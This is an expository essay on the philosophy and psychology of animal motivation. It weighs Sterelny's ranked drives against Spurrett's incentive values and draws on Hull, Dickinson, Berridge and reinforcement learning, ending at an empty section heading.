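# Represented goals or incentive values: what goal-directed control requires

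## The question and its terms

An animal that is short of water can walk to a pond and drink, or it can eat juicy fruit. The pond may be far away or have a predator beside it. The fruit also provides food, but climbing to get it takes energy. Animals often choose well in such cases, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what an animal must have inside it to do so. On one account, the animal represents a goal, such as drinking at the pond, and works out how to reach it. On the other, it attaches values to what it perceives and to what it can do, and takes the option it values most.

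The literature uses several central terms loosely, so they need defining first. A *need* is something the animal requires, bodily or otherwise, whether or not anything in the animal represents it. Water is a need. A *satisfier* is anything that meets a need. The pond and the fruit both meet the need for water, and the fruit also meets the need for energy. The body keeps its water content near a certain level, the *set point*. A *drive* is an internal signal, such as thirst, that pushes the animal towards certain behaviour when the content departs from that level.

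A drive such as thirst does not determine how an animal gets to a pond. The simplest arrangement is *cue-bound control*, in which an internal or external cue triggers a fixed response. An animal under cue-bound control might head for open water whenever it became thirsty and ignore any fruit beside the path. Control by *incentive values* is more discriminating. An incentive value is the motivational worth that the animal's control system assigns to a perceived thing or a possible action. The sight of the pond and the act of reaching for fruit each have an incentive value, and both values rise when the animal is thirsty. The animal does whatever has the highest value at the time, and it can do this without representing the result.

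A *represented goal* is such a picture, or at least functions as one. It is an internal state that stands for an outcome not yet reached, such as the animal drinking, and guides behaviour towards it. An animal with represented goals may be capable of *means-end reasoning*, which is choosing an action by working out what it would lead to and whether that is the goal or a step towards it. For example, a thirsty animal could reason that the pond is behind the hill and the path goes round the hill, so it should take the path.

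Watching the animal walk to the pond once does not show which of these arrangements produced the walk, because any of them could have. They produce different behavior when the animal's needs change or when its actions stop having their usual results.

### Sterelny's account of belief

The current dispute goes back to Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), a book on the evolution of human cognition. The philosopher David Spurrett accepted much of the book but attacked its treatment of motivation in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015). Both philosophers work within Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here means variation that matters to the organism, and natural selection can favour cognitive machinery for handling it where the benefits outweigh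 the drawbacks.

Sterelny asks how the everyday picture of people as agents with beliefs and desires relates to the actual organisation of their minds. He finds a fair match for belief but doubts that there is "even a rough mapping" for desire. Spurrett objects that Sterelny's evolutionary account of belief should also apply to desire, so the dispute is hard to understand without that account.

It starts from an idealised device, the *detection system*, which registers one specific signal and produces one specific response. In Sterelny's example, hair cells on a cockroach's head register a gust of air, and the cockroach runs away. The gust may come from a striking toad or from a person with a magazine, and running is a good response to either. In *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a critical notice of the book, Derek Browne gives the example of ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest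 when they detect oleic acid, a product of decay. Detection systems take few resources to build and run, but other animals can exploit them. A firefly looking for a mate may approach the flash sequence of its own species and find a predator producing it. Spurrett points out that perhaps no organism has a detection system in the strict sense, and that some of Sterelny's own examples are too flexible to qualify, but he keeps the notion as a useful idealisation.

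Whether such a simple device is good enough depends on the environment. Sterelny calls an environment *transparent* when the cues an organism can detect correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it. In a *translucent* environment the correspondence is complicated, and many different cues may indicate the same state of affairs. An environment is *hostile* when other organisms complicate this correspondence because they benefit from doing so, as camouflaged predators do.

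Reed warblers face this kind of hostility from cuckoos, which lay eggs in their nests that can look very like the warblers' own. A warbler decides whether to reject an egg by using its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. Sterelny calls this use of several cues together *robust tracking*. It improves the input side of a detection system, while *response breadth* improves the output side by allowing an organism to respond to the same thing in more than one way. An organism that has registered a predator might flee, approach, or carry on with greater vigilance, perhaps depending on its own condition. Organisms that combine robust tracking with response breadth have what Sterelny calls *decoupled representations*, his belief-like states, which are internal states that track some aspect of the world without having the function of controlling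 any particular behaviour.

David Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, thinks response breadth is the wrong test. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or merely become more alert, but perhaps it registers distant and imminent eagles as different things and has one fixed response to each. Papineau would rather call a representation decoupled when it leads to different responses in combination with different motivational states. An animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. But he cautions that the animal might respond to the shadow by seeking shade and to the fruit by climbing, in which case no single representation serves both ends. Frogs seem to work like this, since damage to a frog's optical system can separate its ability to catch prey from its ability to avoid obstacles.

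Papineau's test shows how much the account of belief leaves for motivation to explain. If seeing the tree does not by itself prompt a particular behaviour, something else in the animal must determine whether it climbs the tree or rests in the shade.

### The positions

Sterelny thinks that for most animals that something is a drive. He asks what an animal that already feels thirst would gain by acting on preferences about drinks. He expects the gain to be small in most cases, chiefly because he thinks signals from inside the body can be trusted in a way that signals from outside cannot. He grants represented goals and means-end reasoning to few species, though how few is a little unclear. Spurrett's reading notes on the book, *Important Sources* (2013), describe Sterelny as apparently agnostic about rats and definite about primates, whereas Spurrett's 2015 paper describes him as definite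 only about hominids. Sterelny thinks the change from drives to preferences is incomplete even in humans, and his least controversial cases come from games of calculation such as bridge and chess.

Spurrett replies that Sterelny has chosen the wrong thing to explain. He proposes that the core of the everyday notion of desire is motivational strength. An agent wants different things to different degrees, and when it cannot do both of two things, it does the one it wants more. An account of motivation therefore needs incentive values before it needs goals or means-end reasoning. He adds that the leading philosophical theories of desire require less than Sterelny does. This is clearer for some theories than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held kind of theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in certain ways.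 In the more sophisticated version, these are whatever actions one believes likely to bring about the desired thing. An agent that fits this description has beliefs about what its actions lead to, and such beliefs are a good part of what means-end reasoning needs. Spurrett answers that where such theories require representations of the world, beliefs mostly supply them, and the desire itself only has to connect states of the world with tendencies to act.

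Spurrett also has an argument about means-end reasoning itself. An animal that can simulate the walk round the hill must still evaluate where the walk ends, and he holds that it does so with the same sensitivity to incentives that it uses in live experience. This seems at least partly right, because a planner that couldn't value results would have no reason to prefer one plan to another. But a planner could in principle value only outcomes, and attach no value to cues or actions until it had worked out where they led. So the argument supports the priority of valuation in general better than it supports the priority of values attached to cues and actions.

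The 2015 paper's priority claim is about what a theory of motivation needs first. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett later added the historical thesis that action-ranking states could have evolved before any belief-like states did. He says explicitly that this is a possible history and that he has not shown it to be the real one.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine approach the question from the experimental psychology of learning and locate value differently. On their account, an agent acts in a goal-directed way when it knows what its action brings about (the *outcome*) and what that outcome is currently worth to it. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of teaching notes on the philosophy of behavioural science, quotes a later statement in which Dickinson describes both requirements: a representation of the causal relation between action and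 outcome, and a representation of the outcome's "current incentive value, or utility". The notes roughly match the first with belief and the second with desire. Dickinson contrasts goal-directed action with habit, in which a stimulus produces a response because past reward strengthened the connection between them.

Incentive value is thus part of a definition of goal-directed action, and an animal can have both represented goals and incentive values. For Dickinson, the value belongs to an outcome that the animal represents, such as the mouthful of water at the end of the walk to the pond. Spurrett's incentive values can belong to the sight of the pond or to the walk itself, and the animal need not represent the mouthful.

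### Two readings of the question

The question of whether goal-directed control requires represented goals may be about what behaviour must be like to count as goal-directed. On Dickinson's definition, if the thirsty animal sets off only because the walk has a high stored value, and knowledge of the water plays no part, then the walk is not goal-directed, however reliably it ends in a drink. No experiment could overturn this, because it follows from a decision about how to use the term. Experimenters still have to find out which animals meet the definition and when. The definition also allows for an animal that knows what a single action brings about and what it is worth, but cannot plan several steps ahead as a chess player does.

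The same words can also express a question about mechanism. Animals find water, switch from the pond to the fruit when the pond becomes dangerous, and stop seeking either once they have had enough. The question is what produces this flexibility, and a definition cannot settle it. Incentive values might account for nearly all of it, in which case much behaviour that looks goal-directed would fall outside Dickinson's definition. Or some adjustments might require the animal to represent what its actions bring about. This second question remains open, and the disagreement between Sterelny and Spurrett is most interesting when read as a disagreement about it.

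### "Preference" and "cue"

Part of that disagreement is verbal, because the two philosophers use "preference" for different things. For Sterelny, a preference is a represented goal fit for means-end reasoning. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, uses the word for a state that encodes the expected value of a situation or an action, and says that such a state need not represent a goal. The two senses give very different counts of the animals that have preferences. Spurrett treats the capacity to learn from reward as a sure sign of preferences in his sense, and bees, flies, ants and cockroaches all have that capacity. So the cockroach, whose escape run is Sterelny's example of a control system too simple for belief, has preferences in Spurrett's sense. The two claims are compatible, because the same animal can run from a gust by a fixed response and choose where to feed by comparing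 values.

Spurrett suspects that he and Sterelny disagree less than they appear to. If Sterelny's drives represent how strongly the animal is motivated to do one thing or another, they have roughly the same role as Spurrett's preferences. Spurrett and Sterelny would still have a substantive disagreement about whether a fixed ranking of drives can decide between competing needs without comparing the values of the options.

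Spurrett attaches values to cues but rejects cue-bound control as a general account of how animals choose. Under cue-bound control, the sight of the pond makes the thirsty animal walk towards it. On Spurrett's account, the sight of the pond has a value, which the animal's control system compares with the values of its other options. If a predator appears at the water's edge, the animal may choose the fruit instead. The difference affects behaviour only when responses compete, so an animal that had only one response to each cue, and never met two cues at once, would behave the same way under either arrangement.

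## Control by drives in a fixed order of priority

An animal can be thirsty and hungry at the same time, so it needs a way to select which response to make. The simplest arrangement is a set of drives that natural selection has ranked in a fixed order of priority.

As an animal loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated, and receptors in the brain respond with a signal that grows with the deficit. Once the signal passes some threshold, the animal starts looking for water. Drinking brings its water content back towards the set point, so the signal fades and the animal stops drinking. *Motivated behaviour*, a textbook chapter on nutrition and feeding, compares this process to a household thermostat, but adds that much human motivation does not regulate anything in this sense. Papineau makes a similar point about the male sex drive. He takes its target to be impregnating the female, whatever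 happens to the hormones that switch the drive on and off.

Hunger works through a second loop of the same kind. If both signals have passed their thresholds and the animal cannot eat and drink at once, a built-in ranking determines which it does first. If thirst ranks higher, the thirst circuit blocks the feeding circuit until the animal has drunk enough. Nothing in the animal has to register how good the water is or how much food it is passing up.

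The drives of the predatory sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* have a roughly fixed order of priority. In the 1970s W. Jackson Davis and colleagues gave slugs the stimuli for two behaviours at once and found that feeding usually took priority. A slug that was laying eggs, however, would not feed, because the hormone that brings on egg-laying also suppresses feeding, however much food is in front of the animal. This presumably keeps the slug from eating its own eggs. The order is not completely rigid, since the same group later found that feeding loses some of its priority when the slug has eaten its fill.

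*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) describes a similar design for robots, known as the *subsumption architecture*. The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things, a second layer makes it wander, and a third makes it explore. All the layers run at the same time, even when a higher layer suppresses the outputs of a lower one, so the robot goes on avoiding obstacles while it explores. The designer decides in advance which layer can override which, and no part of the system compares the merits of exploring and wandering.

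Sterelny thinks that many animals rely on a "built-in motivational hierarchy", and he cites Brooks with approval, but he says little about how the hierarchy works. Spurrett takes him to mean a relatively fixed ranking of drives that is insensitive to both the value of outcomes and the connection between actions and their results. A passage from Sterelny's book, quoted in the blog post *Drives and Preferences* (2005), suggests instead that "the strongest drive determines the action chosen" and the other drives have no effect. Under a fixed ranking, mild thirst overrides severe hunger if thirst ranks higher. If the strongest drive wins, severe hunger overrides mild thirst, but the animal then needs some common scale for comparing the two, which is a step towards Spurrett's position.

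### Sterelny's argument from honest signals

In Sterelny's account of belief, other organisms are a major source of the unreliable cues that make belief-like states worth having. He argues that the inside of a body is different because its parts all benefit when the whole animal survives and reproduces. If the stomach sent false signals of emptiness, it would harm the whole animal, including itself.

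Selection should therefore favour honest signals, and Sterelny expects it to make them clear as well. Any departure from a set point has physiological side effects, such as the change in the blood that accompanies dehydration. Selection can turn these side effects into signals, make them less noisy, and improve the mechanisms that detect them. The resulting internal environment is transparent in Sterelny's sense, meaning that a simple response to a simple cue works well, so it lacks the selection pressure that produced belief-like states.

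This is why Sterelny doubts that selection would gain much by routing action through "preferences about drinks rather than through sensations of thirst". The machinery for preferences takes resources to build and run, and if thirst already gets the animal to water when it needs it, that machinery has to provide some other benefit. In an earlier essay, he points out that we breathe, digest and vary our heart rate without any cognitive representation of the needs involved. Getting a drink takes more varied behaviour than breathing does, but that doesn't mean the animal has to represent the drink in order to want it.

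If this is right, belief and desire need not have evolved together. Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, had already said that an animal could represent its world while relying on "a hierarchy of drives" for motivation. He asked there "what use is a utility function?", meaning an assignment of numbers to options according to how much the agent wants them, and called his own answers speculative. In the same book he criticised Brooks and others for arguing that intelligent behaviour needs no model of the world, saying that their examples involve inanimate things and neglect competitors and predators. His later approval of Brooks on motivation is consistent with this criticism if the inside of a body, like the inanimate world, contains nothing hostile.

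Sterelny does think that preferences have advantages for some animals. They free motivation from immediate feeling, help an animal choose among many possible responses, and let it cope with needs that are new to its lineage. Sneddon (2001), reviewing *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, finds the second idea already in the essays, where motivation becomes more flexible as animals face a greater variety of responses. Sterelny's example of a goal too complex for a drive is social status among primates. The situations that raise an animal's status share no simple pattern of sensation that a drive could respond to, so the animal has to keep track of its social relations instead.

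Papineau doubts that preferences make motivation independent of feeling. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient "Elliott", who had lost the ability to react emotionally to real or imagined situations and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without making it. If Elliott's case generalizes, even a considered preference must be linked to feeling before it can motivate anyone to act.

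### How clear the body's signals are

Spurrett agrees that the parts of a body mostly share an interest. But an environment can be translucent in Sterelny's sense without deception, and Spurrett gives three reasons to expect translucency inside the body.

One limitation is that receptors can detect only some things without using too many of the body's resources. Artificial sweeteners provide no energy, but they set off receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugars. How strongly salt receptors respond depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can reflect different amounts of salt in the food.

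Another is that many cues may bear on a single condition. The human body has separate receptors for warmth, cold and painful extremes of temperature, and they are unevenly distributed. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks and chin, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The nervous system has to combine these signals somehow before a person can respond to being too cold overall.

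The third reason is that greater accuracy requires more receptors, which use more energy and produce more information to process. To limit this, sensory systems generally register differences from a shifting baseline rather than absolute quantities. Signals in a large body also travel some distance and may arrive late or with errors. After someone loses a finger, for example, the nerves that served it can still be active, and the brain's map of the hand does not update automatically.

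These points count more against Sterelny's premise than against his conclusion. Some of the examples are also open to dispute. Sweeteners affect the taste of what an animal has just put in its mouth, and temperature receptors in the skin sit where the body meets the air, so a defender of Sterelny could say that taste and skin temperature both carry information about the outside world. The example of delay is harder to dismiss because it affects thirst itself. Water takes some minutes to pass from the gut into the blood, so an animal that drank until its blood returned to normal would drink too much. Mammals stop sooner because signals from the mouth, throat and gut reduce thirst before the blood has fully changed. Thirst therefore depends on a combination of cues, which is what Sterelny calls robust tracking.

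An animal can combine cues about a need without having preferences, though. Natural selection could build the combination into the circuit for thirst, and the improved signal could still trigger a fixed response and have a fixed priority among the drives. Spurrett's three points concern only tracking, but decoupled representations also require response breadth. For response breadth, he argues separately that even a perfectly accurate signal of need can leave open what to do, because there may be several ways to satisfy the same need.

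Spurrett later challenged the claim of shared interests as well. The genes in one individual do not always have the same interests, and almost any large organism hosts other organisms with interests of their own. Sterelny himself describes a hostile takeover of a body's internal chemistry, in which a parasitic barnacle chemically castrates and feminises the crab it lives on. But this example doesn't show that signals of hunger or thirst are often false, and Sterelny's argument requires them to be honest only most of the time.

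### The cost of a strict ranking

An animal that ranks its drives in a fixed order can choose poorly even when every signal is accurate. In *Important Sources*, Spurrett said he was puzzled that Sterelny said so little about the allocation of "scarce means which have alternative uses", which economists treat as the basic problem of choice. An animal has limited time and energy, so meeting one need leaves less for the others.

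Suppose that an animal ranks water strictly above food, so that it considers food only when two options offer the same amount of water. It can visit one of two patches:

- Patch A has 10 units of water and 1 unit of food.
- Patch B has 9 units of water and 50 units of food.

The animal goes to A and gives up 49 units of food for one extra unit of water. This is the right choice only if a unit of water is worth more to it than 49 units of food. The animal would still choose A if B had a million units of food. Economists call this ordering *lexicographic*, and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no utility function can represent it when both goods vary continuously. This suggests one answer to Sterelny's question about what use a utility function is. An agent with a utility function can give up a little of one good for a lot of another.

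A system of drives would do better in practice than in this example, because drives have thresholds. Once the animal has drunk enough at A, its thirst subsides and hunger takes over, so it need not starve beside the water. But it then has to walk to B to eat, when it could have eaten and drunk in the same place.

An animal that ranks flight above drinking will leave the pond at the faintest scent of a predator, even if it is nearly dying of thirst. This may still be a good policy in many environments, since being eaten once is far worse than often being slightly thirsty. Spurrett accepts that a fixed hierarchy can respond quickly and adequately in a wide range of situations, but he objects that it is brittle, cannot take advantage of unusual circumstances, and is predictable in ways that other organisms can exploit. Selection could make the system less brittle by letting severe thirst raise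 the threshold for flight, and could then adjust that threshold for the quality of the water or the distance of the predator. Each adjustment would improve the animal's choices, but it would also make the ranking less fixed and bring the system closer to a comparison of values. Spurrett argues that an animal needs a common currency to handle trade-offs among many kinds of reward.

Sterelny agrees that some animals do better than a winner-take-all system would allow. Chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating, so they are presumably motivated both to mate and to avoid detection. Sparrows recruit others to feed with them at sites that look risky. Papineau doubts that this behaviour marks an important step in evolution. He says an animal need not choose between motives that call for compatible behaviours, and he would expect any animal that can eat and watch for predators at the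 same time to do both. Brooks's robot is evidence for his view, at least in simple cases. When it wanders, it combines its heading with a push away from nearby obstacles, and so steers around them. The sparrows are a harder case, because a bird that calls others to a feeding site gains safety but may have to share the food. That looks like a trade-off, though a fixed tendency to call at risky sites could produce the same behaviour.

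### Hull's drive theory and its decline

Psychologists once built a general theory of behaviour on drives. Its best-known version is in Clark Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Hull held that bodily needs produce drive, and that drive supplies the energy for behaviour. He treated the tendency to make a response as the product of two quantities:

*E* = *H* × *D*

Here *E* is the strength of the tendency to respond, *H* is the strength of the habit linking a stimulus to the response, and *D* is the current level of drive. Because *H* and *D* are multiplied, a well-trained rat with no drive does not respond, and neither does a very hungry rat that has learned nothing. Habit strength increases when drive falls after the response. On this theory, food rewards a hungry rat because it reduces the drive that hunger produces.

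For Hull, all the animal's needs contribute to one general level of drive, and the particular sensations of hunger or thirst help to determine which habits that drive energises. Sterelny's hierarchy instead has separate drives in an order of priority. Both accounts, however, explain much of motivation by departures from set points.

Several experiments counted against Hull's account of reward. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn a response for a solution of saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. If the rats liked saccharin only because they had learned to associate sweetness with food, its appeal should have faded with repetition, but it showed little sign of doing so. The following year Sheffield and two colleagues showed that male rats would learn to run to a receptive female even when the experimenters always separated the pair before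 ejaculation, which presumably left the male more aroused than before.

Neal Miller and Marion Kessen tested the theory more directly in 1952 by giving hungry rats milk either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Milk delivered to the stomach worked as a reward, which gives Hull some support, but the rats learned faster when they drank the milk.

Experiments with electrical stimulation of the brain raised further problems for Hull's theory. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would press a lever repeatedly to stimulate parts of their own brains, although this met no bodily need. In 1962 David Margules and Olds found places in the hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate feeding, where stimulation made rats eat and the same rats would also work to receive it. If the stimulation made them eat by increasing their hunger, Hull's theory implies that they should have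 avoided it.

Leo Crespi had already found another problem in 1942, when he trained hungry rats to run down an alley for different amounts of food and then changed the amounts. The rats changed speed within a few trials, too quickly for the gradual growth of habit strength to explain. Hull responded by adding a separate incentive factor to his equation.

By then the theory had lost much of its simplicity, and most psychologists eventually turned to theories based on incentives. Kent Berridge evaluates drive reduction alongside set points and incentive motivation in his review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004). In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he says that incentive concepts have largely replaced drive concepts, though the idea of drives as unpleasant states that reward relieves still occasionally appears in neuroscience. Spurrett uses this history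 to argue against Sterelny.

The history does not refute Sterelny outright, because thirst and hunger are real signals and he could reject Hull's theory of reward while keeping a ranking of drives. But Crespi's result is a problem for the ranking too, at least in rats. Equally hungry rats run at different speeds when they have learned to expect different amounts of food, even though a drive that depended only on the body's condition would make them run at the same speed.

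## Incentive values attached to cues and actions

Crespi's rats ran down an alley faster for a larger meal, though they were no hungrier. On an incentive theory, they had learned to value the alley, or the act of running down it, according to what they found at the end. Hunger still matters on this view, but it acts by changing how much the rats value such things.

### How values arise, compete and change

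An incentive value depends on the animal's bodily state and its history, such as whether it has drunk at a particular pond before. It also depends on effort and danger, so a long walk or a predator at the water's edge lowers the value of going to the pond, even if the water is as good as ever.

An incentive value can be attached to a perceived thing or to an action in a particular situation. If it is attached to the sight of the pond, the animal is attracted to the pond and can approach by any open route. If it is attached to turning left at a certain rock, the animal turns left there, but the value does not motivate it to go round to the right when a fallen tree blocks the path. Spurrett counts both kinds of value as preferences in his sense.

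Suppose that walking to the pond has a value of 6 and climbing for fruit has a value of 5. An animal that always takes the highest value walks to the pond. If a predator appears and takes 4 off the value of the walk, the animal climbs instead. Many models use chance weighted by value, so that the animal keeps sampling options that may have improved. A common rule for two options is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*V*₂ − *V*₁))

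where *P* is the probability of choosing the first option, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two values, and exp(*x*) is the number *e* raised to the power *x*. Before the predator appears, the animal walks to the pond about 73% of the time. Afterwards it does so about 5% of the time. Spurrett's argument works with either rule, because an animal already gains if it does the better thing more often than it otherwise would.

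Experience changes the values. The theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can learn from reward, has a simple rule for this:

δ = *r* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + αδ

Here *s* is the situation, such as standing at the rock, and *a* is an action, such as walking on to the pond. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of taking that action in that situation. The reward *r* is a number for how good the result was. The *prediction error* δ is the difference between the reward and the stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the stored value. The arrow means that the new value replaces the old one.

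Suppose the animal has never made the walk, α is 0.5, and a good drink gives a reward of 10. It finds water on the first two trips and a dry pond on the third.

| Trip | Stored value before | Reward | Prediction error | Stored value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

The final value of 3.75 contains no record of water, or of two good trips and a bad one. An animal that had made one trip and received a reward of 7.5 would have the same value. Because the value is stored without the outcome it came from, it is called a *cached value*, and it can stay high after the outcome is no longer valuable.

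Most useful behaviour takes several steps, and only the last one brings the reward. *Temporal-difference learning* handles this by adding the value of the next step to the prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The new symbols are *s*′, the animal's next situation; *a*′, the action it takes there; and γ, a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose that after the second trip the animal sets out from its nest to the rock for the first time. There is no water at the rock, but walking on from there has a value of 7.5. If γ is 0.9, the prediction error is 0.9 × 7.5, or 6.75, and the value of leaving the nest rises from 0 to about 3.4. Value spreads backwards in this way from the drink to earlier actions, so the animal can eventually complete a long journey without representing where it ends.

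Some brains appear to use a signal of this kind. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that the activity of certain dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain made sense as a reward prediction error. As Spurrett describes their findings, the neurons responded to unexpected signs of a later reward but did not change their activity when an expected reward arrived.

### From expected rewards to incentive salience

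The psychology of incentives began with expectations, and the first departure from Hull still assumed that animals represent the outcome. In 1972 the American psychologist Robert Bolles argued that animals learn which cues predict a reward and which actions produce one, and that the expected reward motivates them. He rejected the idea that reward stamps in responses. His account easily explains the behavior of Crespi's rats, but an expectation alone does not explain why an animal moves. Edwin Guthrie had made the same objection decades earlier, when he complained that another theory of expectations left the rat "buried in thought".

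In the 1970s Dalbir Bindra, a psychologist at McGill University, proposed that the cue itself has motivational power. A cue that regularly comes before food takes on some of the food's attraction, he argued, so the animal approaches the cue much as it would approach food. Similarly, if a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, although pecking does nothing to bring the food. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams arranged that each peck at the lit key cancelled the food, and many of their pigeons went on pecking, though a bird that pecked only to get food should have stopped.

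Frederick Toates's *Motivational Systems* (1986) restored the role of bodily state in incentive theory. Hull had multiplied habit by drive, whereas Toates in effect let bodily state scale the attraction of incentives, so that hunger makes food, and the cues for food, more attractive. This explains how a need can guide behaviour without driving it directly, and some of these values change as soon as the need does.

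Berridge and Terry Robinson also distinguished "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Rats make rhythmic tongue movements when they taste something sweet, as human infants do, and researchers can use these movements to measure how much a rat enjoys a taste. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would not eat, but their reactions to sweetness were normal. Stimulation that promoted dopamine release made rats eat more without any sign of greater enjoyment. Berridge concluded that dopamine contributes to "wanting" but not to "liking".

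Berridge calls this kind of "wanting" *incentive salience*. A cue often triggers it as a brief peak of desire, and it makes the cue attractive and hard to ignore. He distinguishes it from cognitive wanting, which aims at a goal and draws on memories and on expectations about what actions lead to. The two usually occur together, and incentive salience can then make a cognitive desire urgent.

Incentive salience depends on two inputs, a cue that predicts reward and the current state of the dopamine system, which hunger, thirst, emotions or drugs can enhance. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* reviews studies in which people who had eaten their fill of M&Ms ate more after seeing cues for them. A motivational pull from the cue itself would explain this, though the result suggests that being full does not always weaken that pull very much.

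The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls does not separate incentives from goals in this way. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes his theory, in which each reward that the genes specify is itself a goal for action. The same specification explains why the animal works for the reward and why it feels emotion on receiving it. Rolls treats Berridge's "wanting" as approach behaviour that results from classical conditioning, which can influence actions aimed at a reward. He thinks his scheme is economical, since genes that made an animal enjoy a reward but not work for it would be of little use.

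In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft, the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses addiction to argue that the states Berridge calls "wantings" are really goals or intentions. An addict who usually injects a drug will accept it in a form he has to snort, so he seems to want the drug and not just the familiar actions. He may also plan at length to get it while expecting no pleasure from it. Carruthers set the draft aside because it overlapped with a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Berridge, and he asks readers to cite that instead. The addict example shows that some addicts represent what they are after. But the representation could belong to cognitive wanting, with incentive salience supplying the urgency, so "wanting" itself need not be a goal.

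### Spurrett's efficiency argument

Bindra, Toates and Berridge were explaining how animals work, while Spurrett asks why evolution would have produced animals that work this way. In *The Descent of Preferences*, circulated as a draft in 2018 and published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 2021, he argues that values help an animal select actions efficiently, so that it gets more of what it needs while giving up less to get it.

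Choosing between actions is difficult because they differ in many ways at once. An animal may have to choose between drinking at a safe site and eating at a dangerous one where it might also find a mate. The options also differ in how much energy and time they take, how risky they are, and what the animal gives up by not doing something else. The animal's needs keep changing too, so the best choice in the morning may be a poor one by noon.

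Animals must also choose between activities because they use the same limbs for many purposes. A dog, for example, cannot walk and scratch at the same time. Spurrett contrasts this with an imagined creature built like a Swiss Army knife, with one part for drinking, another for putting food in its mouth and a third for scratching its head. Such a creature would seldom have to choose between activities, but it would be very large and most of its parts would be idle. The physiologist Charles Sherrington used the term *final common path* for the last stage at which the nervous system can resolve a conflict between incompatible movements. A fixed rule could resolve the conflict, but Spurrett points out that this stage is also a convenient place for values to influence the choice, because the competing movements already meet there.

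Each action available to an animal could have a value that rises and falls with the animal's needs and opportunities. A dehydrated animal would then tend to do things that lead to water, and one that has just detected a predator would tend to defend itself. These values would serve the animal's need for water or safety even if nothing in the animal represented being hydrated or safe. The values need not be learned. Natural selection could in principle build in the whole ranking of actions, although Spurrett does not know of an animal that has values and cannot learn.

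Brooks's work in robotics suggests an objection to representing values. He held that the world is its own best model, and his followers have warned that consulting internal representations before acting creates a bottleneck. Spurrett replies that an animal may be able to see a pond, but nothing at the pond shows how much that animal would gain from drinking now. A value can also be a very sparse representation, perhaps no more than a difference in activity within the circuits that already control the movement, so it need not slow anything down.

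Spurrett attaches several conditions to the claim. The animal's capacities must have alternative uses, since a part that does one thing in response to one signal, such as a car's airbag, doesn't need values. The environment must not be so transparent that simple responses to cues already work well. The gains must also outweigh the burden of the machinery, and natural selection must be able to reach the design from what the animal already has. The last two conditions would apply to almost any useful trait, so they do little to show how common values should be. Spurrett relies instead on evidence that reward learning is widespread, occurring in crabs, crayfish and relatives of octopuses as well as in insects and vertebrates.

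Spurrett does not expect values to govern everything an animal does. An animal may switch from foraging to flight when danger passes some threshold, and compare values only among ways of foraging. Herring gulls are sensitive to an egg's size, shape, position and colour when choosing which eggs to brood, but this does not show that they weigh brooding against every alternative in the same detail. Spurrett suggests that animals may have a patchwork of incomplete comparisons. That leaves some room for a hierarchy like Sterelny's, but Spurrett adds that even switching between modes has advantages and disadvantages, and that very hungry animals often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid.

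### The wrong target

This positive case underlies Spurrett's charge that Sterelny set out to explain the wrong thing. Spurrett supports the charge with the everyday notion of wanting one thing more than another, and with the scientific notions of reward in behavioural psychology and utility in economics. Reward and utility both rank states and actions by desirability without requiring the agent to represent a goal.

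Economics gives Spurrett less support than this suggests. As he explains in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (2014), most economists define utility as a description of consistent choices and make no claim about psychology. Such a utility function is compatible with incentive values in the agent's head, with represented goals, or with neither. Psychology and neuroscience give him better evidence because they make claims about what produces the choices.

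By 2018 he had also moderated his charge that Sterelny chose the wrong target, and instead described Sterelny's project as different from his own. In *The Descent of Preferences* he distinguishes his preferences from desires, which he takes to be states of the whole person that can help rationalise an intentional action. His preferences belong to parts of the cognitive system, and the animal need not be aware of them. This account of preferences does little to answer Sterelny's doubts about everyday desire, since an animal could have values of this modest kind without having desires in the fuller sense.

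In the same paper, Spurrett concedes that the dispute is partly verbal if Sterelny's drives already encode strength of need or strength of motivation. But strength of need is different from strength of motivation. A signal that encodes only how thirsty the animal is will be the same whether the nearest water is ten metres or a kilometre away, so it cannot be used to rank one pond above another. The two positions agree only if drives also reflect the opportunities the animal detects, and Spurrett's wording suggests that he has this kind of drive in mind.

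### Values before beliefs

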